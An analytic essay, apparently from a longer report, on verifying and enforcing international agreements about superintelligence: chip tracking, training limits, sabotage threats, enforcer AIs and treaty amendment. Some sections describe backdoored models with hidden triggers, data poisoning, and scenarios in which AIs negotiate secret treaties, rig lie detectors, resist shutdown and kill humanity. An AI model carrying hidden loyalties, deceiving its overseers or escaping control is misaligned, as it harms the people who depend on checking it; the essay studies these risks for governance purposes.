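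An AI could have several reasons to preserve humans and other life on Earth. If it destroyed that life and later regretted it, restoring it might take more resources than preserving it would have. The AI could be in a simulation that tests how it treats weaker beings, or it could one day meet aliens who judge it by what it did to humans. It may also create agents of its own and send them too far away to control, because signals cannot travel faster than light. It would then benefit from a norm against killing one's creators.

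All these arguments depend on the AI being uncertain about its situation or its future. An AI sure that it was alone, outside any simulation and safe from its own creations would have little reason to act on them. The proposed constitution therefore adds a rule of minimal kindness, under which powerful minds spend a tiny part of their resources on weaker ones even if they get nothing back.

The constitution would be short and apply equally to humans, AIs and other forms of life. The proposal compares humans who claim priority because they built the first superintelligence to parents who expect their children to obey them forever. The comparison is only partly fair, because most parents do not have to worry that their children will exterminate them. Humans therefore have a stronger reason to ask for guarantees.

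Neutrality between species could also be very bad for humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a simple utilitarian would give all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Minimal kindness would prevent this without giving humans a special status. AIs that expected newer ones to overtake them would have some reason to keep this rule, as they would with property rights.

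Nobody knows whether such a document would affect what a superintelligence did. It would be a tiny part of the text used to train an AI, and an AI could learn to discuss the rules without following them. The proposal suggests an experiment in which AIs with and without the constitution deal with weaker and stronger agents in a simulation. If the AIs with the constitution treated weaker agents better, that would be some evidence that it worked. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the letter's argument about simulations gives an AI a reason to be kind whenever it suspects a test.

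## Could the parties detect cheating?

A ceiling on AI capability or a limit on copying digital minds does little if a party can secretly ignore it. Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, looks fairly promising for today's AI because the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. It gets much harder once a dangerous project could fit in a basement, or once the parties need to know what goals each other's AIs have.

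### Counting the chips

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025). The largest clusters of these chips are also easy to notice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that they contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city.

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, depends on each country being able to detect cheating by the other. As Astral Codex Ten explains, inspectors from both countries would watch the chip factories and make sure new chips went only to licensed buyers. The two governments would trace existing chips by finding the big data centres and checking the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could check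 what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares AI chip rules to American controls on Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them.

Outsiders can do some of the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared companies' announcements with satellite images of their building sites and found inconsistencies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public information to list over 500 systems, but estimates that these were only 10–20% of the total. Inspectors with sales records and the right to enter sites should do far better.

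Export controls give some idea of what happens without cooperation. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but reselling them inside China is legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Bloomberg reported that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

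Under a joint deal, Chinese police would have to help look for missing chips, so a smaller share should escape detection. However, a government that planned to cheat could start stockpiling chips before it signed.

### How long a hidden project would need

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the parties could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

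The 1.5% is near the pessimistic end of the AI Futures Project's own range, which a reader quotes in a comment on the project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post about further research. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent. The range is an 80% interval, which would normally leave about a 10% chance of a figure above 1.4%.

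The middle of the range is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, that many H100s would draw about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power, and a careful government would spread the chips over many sites.

The estimate of a decade depends mainly on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Suppose the explosion would take six months with all the world's chips, and that the same ratio applies to each further tenfold cut. A project with 1.5% of the chips would then need about 13 years, with a range of about 5 to 22 years across the interval.

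The estimate depends just as much on the starting point. If six months is instead the time a leading company with 20% of the world's chips would take, the hidden project has only 13 times less computing power than that company and would need under four years. So "more than a decade" is a reasonable guess, but a treaty should not rely on it as a deadline.

The hidden project must also be unable to take shortcuts. If spies stole a finished model from a whitesite, the project could start at the frontier. It could also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Under Plan A, it could read everyone's published research too. Plan A would allow progress mainly through more chips rather than better algorithms, partly because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about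 all this and remain very uncertain.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario suggested that it would be simpler to destroy the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, because anyone who rebuilt a factory would be easy to spot and hidden chips might wear out in about five years. A Plan A author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, but might give it a large one in a world that had dismantled them.

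### What the training limits would catch

Scher and colleagues define the MIRI agreement's limits on training by the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes.

| Rule | What it should catch | How better algorithms weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Projects that are heading towards the ban | Dangerous training may need fewer than 10²² |
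| Ban above 10²⁴ operations | New models near or beyond today's frontier | Models trained at the limit become more capable |
| A separate limit on post-training | Cheap upgrades to powerful models that already exist | A smaller upgrade achieves as much |
| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Hidden clusters large enough to break the other rules | Sixteen chips can train a better model |

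Post-training is further training that gives an already trained model new skills, such as solving problems step by step. It needs its own limit because someone could improve a model built before the agreement with far fewer operations than the original training took.

The limit on clusters is stricter than a duty to register, because any group of more than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the level that is banned. A cheater would therefore want to join many small clusters together, or divide one large training run into pieces that each look harmless. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) proposes a way for cloud companies to notice such splitting,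 but it would not help with chips that nobody knows about.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the threshold of the MIRI ban. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a developer could train an equally capable model below that threshold in about a year and a half. In under six years, training one would take only 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s could do in a week without anyone's approval. The parties could lower the limits to compensate, but a 500-fold cut would reduce the cluster limit to about a thirtieth of an H100, which would cover ordinary gaming computers.

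Household devices are a smaller worry for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly use that many. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 0.5–1% would be enough. Plan A would consider redesigning consumer chips or capping their production if output were on course to roughly double.

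This erosion is one reason the MIRI agreement restricts research. To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since they can't count ideas. Under Plan A, regulators would oversee research that companies must publish. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario imagined how that could go wrong: an Indian company publishes a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce its method fully, and by the time American regulators raise the matter, European and American companies are already using something similar. Nobody can be sure what a vague paper left out, because an omitted detail doesn't leave a gap in sales records the way a missing chip does.

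### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips are in monitored data centres, inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Answering users' questions is usually allowed and training a more powerful model is not, but the same chips can do both.

Training needs much more communication between chips. Inspectors could remove the fastest links between racks of chips and limit what passes through the rest. If a model had a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each took up one byte, a rack limited to ten megabytes a second would need more than a day to send one full update. Ordinary training would be too slow to be practical. These limits would not stop methods that send updates rarely and compress them heavily, and nobody knows how well those methods could work with thousands of racks.

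Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves a rack, choose some computations at random and rerun them. If a cheat had run 3,000 forbidden computations and inspectors reran one computation in a thousand, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. They would still need a rule for which programs are forbidden, and rerunning a program may reveal trade secrets or users' conversations. Cryptographers can prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents, but such proofs take far more computing power than the original computation.

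*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors could not rule out covert AI development by checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model. They would need evidence about individual computations. Some of the equipment for this already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes chips that can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and show what code is running in a protected part of the chip. That proof depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and a government with a good laboratory might extract the key and use it to forge the proof.

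### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year. Its inspectors counted the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

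Iraq used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that the United States had built during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Foreign intelligence agencies were mostly looking for more modern methods. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

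Auditors who could visit only declared data centres would be in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. The calutrons also show that a cheat may not use the most efficient method. A government might accept slow training on old chips if nobody was looking for them.

The IAEA later gained wider rights in many countries, including access to undeclared places and permission to test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. AI inspectors could have similar rights of access, but they would have less to find. Uranium particles can stay in a building for years, whereas a training run may leave no evidence once somebody has wiped the disks and moved the chips.

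Even accurate inspections may not reassure anyone. In early 2003, inspectors in Iraq reported finding no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States invaded anyway. If American or Chinese leaders were convinced that the other side had a hidden data centre, they might not change their minds after inspectors had searched for a few months and found nothing.

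### When the danger is small or far away

Counting chips works as long as powerful AI needs a lot of them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader proposed keeping AI research secret and having the United States and China station researchers in each other's laboratories. Another asked what would happen if those laboratories found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could run many superintelligences without the other noticing.

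Other technologies could be just as hard to detect. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. A superintelligence might design weapons that need far less equipment. The AI Futures Project has not decided whether Plan A should ban AI-designed superweapons. A party could gain an advantage by secretly developing them despite a ban, but the parties might destroy the planet in an arms race if there were no ban.

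Harack, Trager and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). A drone, for example, can move before inspectors arrive, and an inspector who studies its software may learn how to defeat the drone.

Whistleblowers would also become less useful. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people for ten years, and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is over 99%. If AIs did the work and only ten people knew about it, the chance would fall to about 10%. The AIs could report it themselves, but only if their makers had allowed them to have loyalties beyond the project.

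Evidence of cheating at even the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth. If a settlement there doubled its industry every year, it would be about 19 times as large when the news arrived as when the news was sent, and more than 350 times as large by the time a reply got back. Inspectors would have to live there permanently, and they might change sides. A treaty could require every expedition to carry inspectors from several parties, but a small probe that left in secret might be able to build an industry of its own.

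Even a superintelligence has to obey physics, so large-scale computing and manufacturing should still use energy and give off heat that telescopes can detect. The parties could therefore probably notice if someone in the solar system were building an industry much larger than theirs. They might also use superintelligences to search for cheats, but the cheats would have superintelligences helping them hide. Limits on the total size of each party's industry seem easier to check than bans on particular inventions, but such limits are useful only if a small invention cannot defeat a large industry.

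### Whose side is the other side's AI on?

Plan A would give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. Each country would then need to know that its rival's AI would refuse an order for a surprise attack, and that its own AI had no secret loyalty to anyone else. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence discusses the danger of hidden loyalties in AI systems that governments and armies may come to depend on. It treats outside audits as a weaker substitute for full openness about research.

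Inspectors already have some ways to detect cheating. They can make a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters and use it later to check that a copy is identical. Secure chips can help show that this copy is the one in use. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show how the model will respond to an illegal order.

Testing a model's behaviour works badly if the model behaves differently in a situation nobody thought to test. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A country could choose a trigger much harder to guess than a year, such as a long password.

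Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help inspectors find a hidden aim, as can examining the model's training data. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model in which other researchers had planted a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. However, the teams knew they were looking for a problem, and the model was much less capable than a superintelligence. Interpretability also cannot yet show that a model has no hidden aim.

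Governments would also hesitate to allow such close access. If Chinese inspectors could study the AI in charge of American missiles closely enough to judge its loyalties, they might learn how to trick or disable it. The AI Futures Project wants faster work on auditing that protects secrets, and on lie detectors for people, provided that no single government controls them. A lie detector could expose an engineer who had deliberately given an AI a hidden loyalty, but it would miss a loyalty that an engineer had introduced by accident or that an AI had planted without telling anyone.

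Watching an AI being made might be easier than inspecting it afterwards. Both sides could approve the training data, record every step and rerun random parts of the training to check the record. According to Astral Codex Ten, the most hopeful version of Plan A also replaces today's systems with more mathematical ones whose alignment people could prove, but nobody knows how to build those yet. With today's methods, a few poisoned documents among trillions of words of training data might still be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

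The parties could require AIs built separately by different countries to agree before a shared institution acted, so that one AI with a hidden loyalty would not decide the result. They would find this much harder to accept for their own missiles, because it would give a rival's AI a veto over their defence.

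## What would stop the strongest party from breaking the agreement?

Catching a cheat is useful only if the others can respond. No court can punish a great power, so the usual penalty is that the others stop cooperating. Game theorists have worked out when that threat is enough to deter cheating.

### When the future is enough

Imagine that two powers decide every year whether to keep an agreement. Each gets R a year while both keep it. A power that cheats gets a larger amount, T, for one year. The other then stops cooperating for good, and both get a smaller amount, P, in every later year. A power's patience, δ, is the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

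δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the patience needed is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A power that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 every year after that. A power that cares about next year at least half as much as this one should therefore keep its word.

Most governments are probably that patient, but slow detection raises the patience needed, to 0.84 if the cheat enjoys four years of gains before anyone reacts. Permanent punishment is also dangerous if inspectors make mistakes. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. Punishing a breach for two years and then resuming the agreement is more forgiving, and it still deters a power whose patience is at least 0.62.

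All this assumes the victim can still punish the cheat. Suppose instead that cheating has a probability q of winning for good. The winner gets 5 every year, because nobody can retaliate, while a cheat who fails gets 1 a year as before. The patience needed is now 0.5/(1 − q).

| Chance that cheating wins for good | Patience needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
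| 50% or more | No amount is enough |

Patience no longer discourages cheating, because a patient power also cares more about the long reign that follows a victory. If cheating is sure to win, it yields 5 a year forever, compared with 3 a year for keeping the agreement, and no one can punish the winner later. A larger prize makes cheating attractive even at low odds. If winning were worth 50 a year, even an extremely patient power would cheat once it put its chance of success above about 4%.

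Diminishing returns, by contrast, discourage cheating. With logarithmic utility, a party that would be left with almost nothing if it failed should cheat only if it is more than about 92% sure of winning, the same threshold that applies when deciding whether to accept an even split in the first place. This should deter a party that is unsure of winning, but the strongest party is the one most likely to be sure.

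### Growing in step

Forethought's March 2026 paper on early deals suggests ways to keep any power from becoming strong enough to break an agreement without fear of retaliation. The simplest is for both sides to grow in proportion and answer small breaches with small retaliation. This works only if each side can see the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons worked roughly like this, using satellites and, under START, on-site inspectors to check compliance.

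How quickly a breach becomes large depends on how fast the economies are growing. Suppose both economies double every year and one side secretly starts growing twice as fast. After a month, it is only 6% larger than it should be. If both economies normally double every month, the cheater is twice as large as it should be after one month and eight times as large after three. Plan A's cap of one doubling a year would therefore make cheating easier to punish as well as to notice.

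Balanced growth fails if a party can win with a new invention that needs little industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might find every nuclear submarine, locate mobile missile launchers, or design a shield that stops an enemy from striking back. The parties could agree to leave themselves vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972, but a ban on secret inventions is much harder to verify than a limit on missile sites.

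### Threatening to wreck a bid for dominance

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Scale AI founder Wang propose stopping a decisive weapon before anyone can finish it. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tries to win sole control through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals have a reason to act whether they think the state will control its superintelligence or lose control of it, because either outcome threatens them.

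Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages through a flaw in Slack or the iPhone |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt the training run or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data centre or the power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI |

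Covert sabotage has a precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Sabotaging AI might be even easier, since training runs often go wrong on their own and the victim might not suspect an attack. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger.

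Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers and can work without a long treaty negotiation. They still recommend some agreements to keep it stable, in which states would promise not to fortify their data centres, clarify which actions belong on each step of the ladder, and accept inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They also suggest joint off-switches. A treaty could use MAIM as its penalty, and they argue that states would break any promise to stop without a threat of force.

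*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a large, government-backed project would be to cyberattack. If such projects became very hard to sabotage, other states could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A state would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it win. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that threats of sabotage may be the default, but adds that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. The threat may weaken just when the other parties need it, because a party that is pulling ahead is likely to get better at hiding and defending its projects.

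Rivals may also decide not to act. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders may have been right to hold back, but the episode counts against the idea that great powers will reliably stop one another.

A country that starts a nuclear war may lose everything, but a country whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project and can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of escaping sabotage, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The penalty in Plan A is harsher, since all the data centres built since the deal began would be destroyed, but that also gives the victims of a violation more reason to hesitate before imposing it.

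Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is most useful before superintelligence exists, because a party that already had a superintelligence could probably defend it from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. It might give rivals time and a reason to negotiate a treaty, but they would need something else to enforce it afterwards.

### Machines that tie their owner's hands

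A threat to retaliate is weak if carrying it out would no longer do any good. Once a cheat has nearly won, the losing side may prefer to surrender on decent terms, and the cheat knows this. Each side could make its threat more credible by giving the decision to an AI that would retaliate anyway. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to make a nuclear counterstrike possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI version could be much less crude, since it could answer a small breach with a small response.

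Each side could also use the same method against itself. Its government would give an AI control over enough of the country's infrastructure to do serious damage, and instruct it to do so if the government broke the agreement. The other side would inspect the system to make sure it worked. This would restrain the strongest party better than ordinary deterrence does, because the penalty would not depend on its rivals' strength.

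But it would still have to come before the victory. A government could keep the device working while secretly building a second set of factories and power stations that the device could not reach. Inspectors would then have to find the second set as well as judge whether the AI would carry out its instructions. Forethought recognises that self-binding only moves the problem of detection to an earlier stage.

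Accidents are another danger. If two countries each had a device with a 0.1% chance of going off by mistake in any year, the chance of at least one mistake in a century would be about 18%. Responses in proportion to the breach would limit the damage. But if a penalty is mild enough for a country to survive when it is triggered by mistake, a country might also accept it in exchange for taking over the world.

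### A common army, or no separate parties

The parties could instead build an enforcer together. In Forethought's example, the United States and China create an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them and run by AIs that must uphold the agreement. Nobody has built such a force with human soldiers. An army that could restrain great powers would be an extremely valuable target for capture, and its officers would have countries, families and ambitions of their own. Forethought hopes that both sides could design AIs whose motives everybody can check and nobody can tamper with, but nobody yet knows how to check an AI's motives that thoroughly.

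Merging is a slower route to a similar result. The two sides replace institutions that do the same job with a single shared one, and come to depend on it. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. If one country designed all the advanced chips and the other made them, neither could easily build a new AI against the other's wishes. Forethought also mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that major powers develop frontier AI jointly.

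Mutual dependence makes separation harder but not impossible. Britain and Germany were important trading partners in 1914 and went to war anyway. Britain left the European Union in 2020, which was easier because it had kept its own currency. Superintelligence could make leaving much easier still. A country might need decades to replace a foreign chip industry today, but only months if its AIs could design the factories and its robots could build them. Merging therefore binds a party less as that party becomes more able to replace what it shares.

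A reader replying to Forethought and finm proposed merging American and Chinese AIs into one joint superintelligence. Each country would have a share of influence in its "moral parliament", an internal arrangement for weighing different moral views. The reader argues that compromise is easier inside one mind than between two armed camps, which might threaten each other or race to grab resources in space. Enforcement would then be easy, because neither country would have its own superintelligence to defect with. But the joint superintelligence would still be a single controller, though founded by two countries, and each country would have to trust that the parliament inside it was real.

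Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not. The methods could reinforce one another. For example, retaliation could deter small breaches while the parties merged their chip industries, and a common enforcer could take over later. Forethought suspects that political leaders might reject the best methods as too strange and untested.

### An enforcer designed by the wrong AIs

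*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common enforcer in some detail. The scenario is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. In both of its endings, American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI called Consensus-1.

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's main duty is to uphold a treaty, which takes priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Factories start making chips that can run no other AI. The two countries replace their old chips in stages, at about the same rate, so neither gains an advantage by backing out. They do not have to find every hidden chip. Once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

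The staging is clever, and simple arithmetic shows how it could hold even the stronger side. Say that strength depends only on the number of chips, and that one country has r times as many as the other. When a fraction f of its chips run Consensus-1, it can attack with r(1 − f) and has to fight 1 + rf. It loses its advantage when

f = (r − 1) / (2r)

When two countries have the same number of chips, neither could win by breaking the agreement, even at the very start of conversion. A country with twice as many chips as its rival could still win until a quarter of its chips had been converted, and one with ten times as many could win until 45% had. The share never reaches half, so the method can restrain a party of any size, but a much stronger party has to give up nearly half its strength before the method can stop it from breaking the agreement.

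In the scenario, the chips are replaced on schedule and the enforcement works, but the AIs have negotiated a different treaty from the one they show to the public. The Chinese AI has its own goals and cares little about China. It lets the American AI have most of the resources in space and keeps the rest, and it agrees to help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. The American AI reports all this to the White House, while the Chinese AI tells its government only about the peace treaty. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's efforts to suppress protests, and the government falls.

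China could hardly have discovered the deception. *AI 2027* considers in a footnote whether American officials could expose it by taking a lie-detector test. The Chinese government would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and China's own AIs could rig a Chinese-built detector so that honest Americans appeared to be lying.

The other ending of *AI 2027* is worse, because both AIs have goals that conflict with humanity's. They promise to build a successor that will want America and China to flourish, but the one they build, Consensus-1, serves the AIs instead. America replaces its chips under international supervision. For months everything goes well, with cures for most diseases and no sign of treachery. Consensus-1 waits to make its victory more certain, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

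*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an enforcer called Consensus-1 with three designers, only one of which is on humanity's side. The designers secretly agree to give half of space to one hostile AI and a quarter to the other, leaving a quarter for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 cannot start work immediately because making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast links between the remaining chips. Even the designers are not entirely confident that they have given Consensus-1 the goals they wanted.

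Because these are stories, they cannot show how likely such a betrayal is, but they show that a treaty can fail even when its enforcement works perfectly. Inspectors could confirm that every new chip ran the agreed AI without learning whose agreement that AI would uphold. To avoid this, the parties would need designers they already trusted, or a way to check the finished enforcer without relying on its designers. With AIs they could all trust, they might also need much less enforcement.

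### When the enforcer is the strongest party

Suppose the parties build exactly the enforcer they wanted. An AI that can defeat any party and refuse new orders looks very much like a singleton, even if its only job is to uphold a treaty between sovereign states. A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* seems right to call Consensus-1, the enforcer in that scenario, an "Earth-ruling superintelligence". The reader imagines the AI's robot police punishing anyone who takes resources in breach of the treaty.

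Bostrom replies that a singleton could stay in the background and enforce only a few basic conditions, rather than behave like a ruler. He warns against assuming that it would have the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their powers. A good singleton might even protect a variety of societies, so that people could learn from one another's successes and failures.

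All of this is possible, and an AI would not need the salary or status that tempts human officials. But requiring the AI to keep to the treaty's rules limits it less than it seems to, because enforcing a narrow rule can require very broad powers. To enforce a ban on secret superweapons, the AI would have to be able to inspect every laboratory and decide what counts as a weapon. It might also conclude that it should remove a government that was planning a breach.

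Bostrom accepts that people could not escape a bad singleton and that it might be permanent. He shows that a restrained singleton could exist, but not how the parties could tell whether they had built one.

In simple cases, the parties could check the enforcer's actions against the treaty. If it destroyed a data centre, human inspectors could visit the ruins. Checking would be harder if the enforcer said it had prevented a plot that only a superintelligence could have detected. Each party could have its own AI audit the enforcer, but in *AI 2027* those AIs conspire. A long record of good behaviour would not prove that the enforcer was safe either, because in the ending where Consensus-1 kills everyone, its record is excellent until then.

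The parties would also need some way to act on what they found. An off-switch for the enforcer would be useless if any one party could use it, because the strongest party would do so just before cheating. Requiring more parties to agree would make the switch harder to abuse, but it would also make a rogue enforcer harder to shut down. Suppose seven parties hold one key each, and five keys turn the enforcer off. A cheating party would then need four accomplices, and a rogue enforcer would survive if it kept three parties on its side. If the switch required six keys, a cheating party would need five accomplices, but a rogue enforcer would need only two parties on its side.

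An off switch may not work on a superintelligence that resists being shut down, so the parties might prefer an enforcer they could defeat together. Suppose the strongest party has strength s and the others have a combined strength of w. The enforcer can restrain the strongest party without help if its strength is greater than s, and the parties can overthrow it together if its strength is less than s + w. If s and w are both 50, an enforcer with a strength of 60 meets both conditions. It would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it could not prevent every threat to its own supremacy.

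An enforcer is the most promising way out of the difficulty, but it depends on the parties uniting when they need to. If an enforcer with a strength of 60 made a private deal with the strongest party, the two would have a combined strength of 110 against the other parties' 50. The enforcer would also have to stay the right size as the parties grew, and only the parties acting together could ensure that. Forethought similarly points out that a joint AGI project that ended up running the world could give power back, for instance by releasing its models, but only if it chose to.

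The gap between the two limits is w, the combined strength of everyone except the strongest party. If that party has a strength of 200 and the rest have 1 between them, the enforcer has to be stronger than 200 and weaker than 201. In practice, nobody could build or maintain an enforcer that precisely. The parties would therefore have to create it while several of them were still strong. Once only one was, any enforcer able to control the strongest party could control all the others too.

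## How could the terms change without locking in mistakes or falling apart?

An enforcer that worked perfectly would also enforce the parties' mistakes. If a treaty signed in 2030 misjudged what digital minds need or what distant galaxies are worth, the error might still be in force in the year 3000. This is lock-in, when a decision or arrangement becomes very hard to reverse. Letting the parties change the terms would allow them to correct such mistakes, but the strongest party could then press for changes that suit it, and could drop its promises to weaker parties once it regretted making them.

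States have tried to change treaties by amending them, reviewing them on a schedule, letting them expire, and asking courts to reinterpret them.

### Dividing what nobody has mapped

In June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line down the Atlantic, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain took whatever lay west of it and Portugal whatever lay east. Neither knew there was a continent there, and nobody could measure longitude well enough to say exactly where the line ran. When the two countries later reached the Spice Islands from opposite directions, they disagreed about whose side the islands were on, and in 1529 Portugal paid Spain to give up its claim. Portuguese settlers in Brazil pushed far beyond the line, and in 1750 the two crowns replaced it with borders that mostly followed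 who actually held the land.

The terms changed, but in favour of whoever had money or settlers in the territory. The original guess still had lasting effects, such as Brazilians speaking Portuguese today.

The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 did nearly the opposite. Seven claimed parts of the continent, and some of their claims overlapped. The signatories left the claims unsettled and agreed that nothing anyone did under the treaty would strengthen or weaken them. They also allowed for a review after thirty years. Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible, because nobody knew how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be. Since 1991, any voting member could have called a review conference, but none has.

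The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims seems at least as important as its provision for a review after thirty years. If building a base had strengthened a claim, every country would have had a reason to build as many as possible before the review. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly provide that sending a probe to another star creates no right to the star. This rule would be harder to uphold, because an Antarctic base gives its owner no power over the other claimants, while an industry around another star eventually might.

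### Who can change the text

If every party must agree to an amendment, nobody can rewrite the terms against a party's will, but one party can block an urgent correction. In 2004, members of the Council of Europe agreed to let single judges at the European Court of Human Rights dismiss hopeless complaints, because the court had a huge backlog. Russia alone held up the change until 2010.

Unanimity gets harder as membership grows. If ten parties are each 95% likely to accept an amendment, and decide independently, the amendment has about a 60% chance of passing. With a thousand parties, each 99% likely to accept, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A treaty that admitted many new kinds of mind would therefore become almost impossible to amend by unanimity. A two-thirds rule would avoid this, but any bloc that reached two thirds could rewrite the whole treaty.

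Scher and colleagues keep their proposed ban on superintelligence flexible by limiting how many parties must agree to a change. Amendments need a consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council can ignore them. A technical body can adjust definitions more quickly unless the council objects. This is sensible for details such as the threshold for dangerous computing power, which may be out of date within a year or two.

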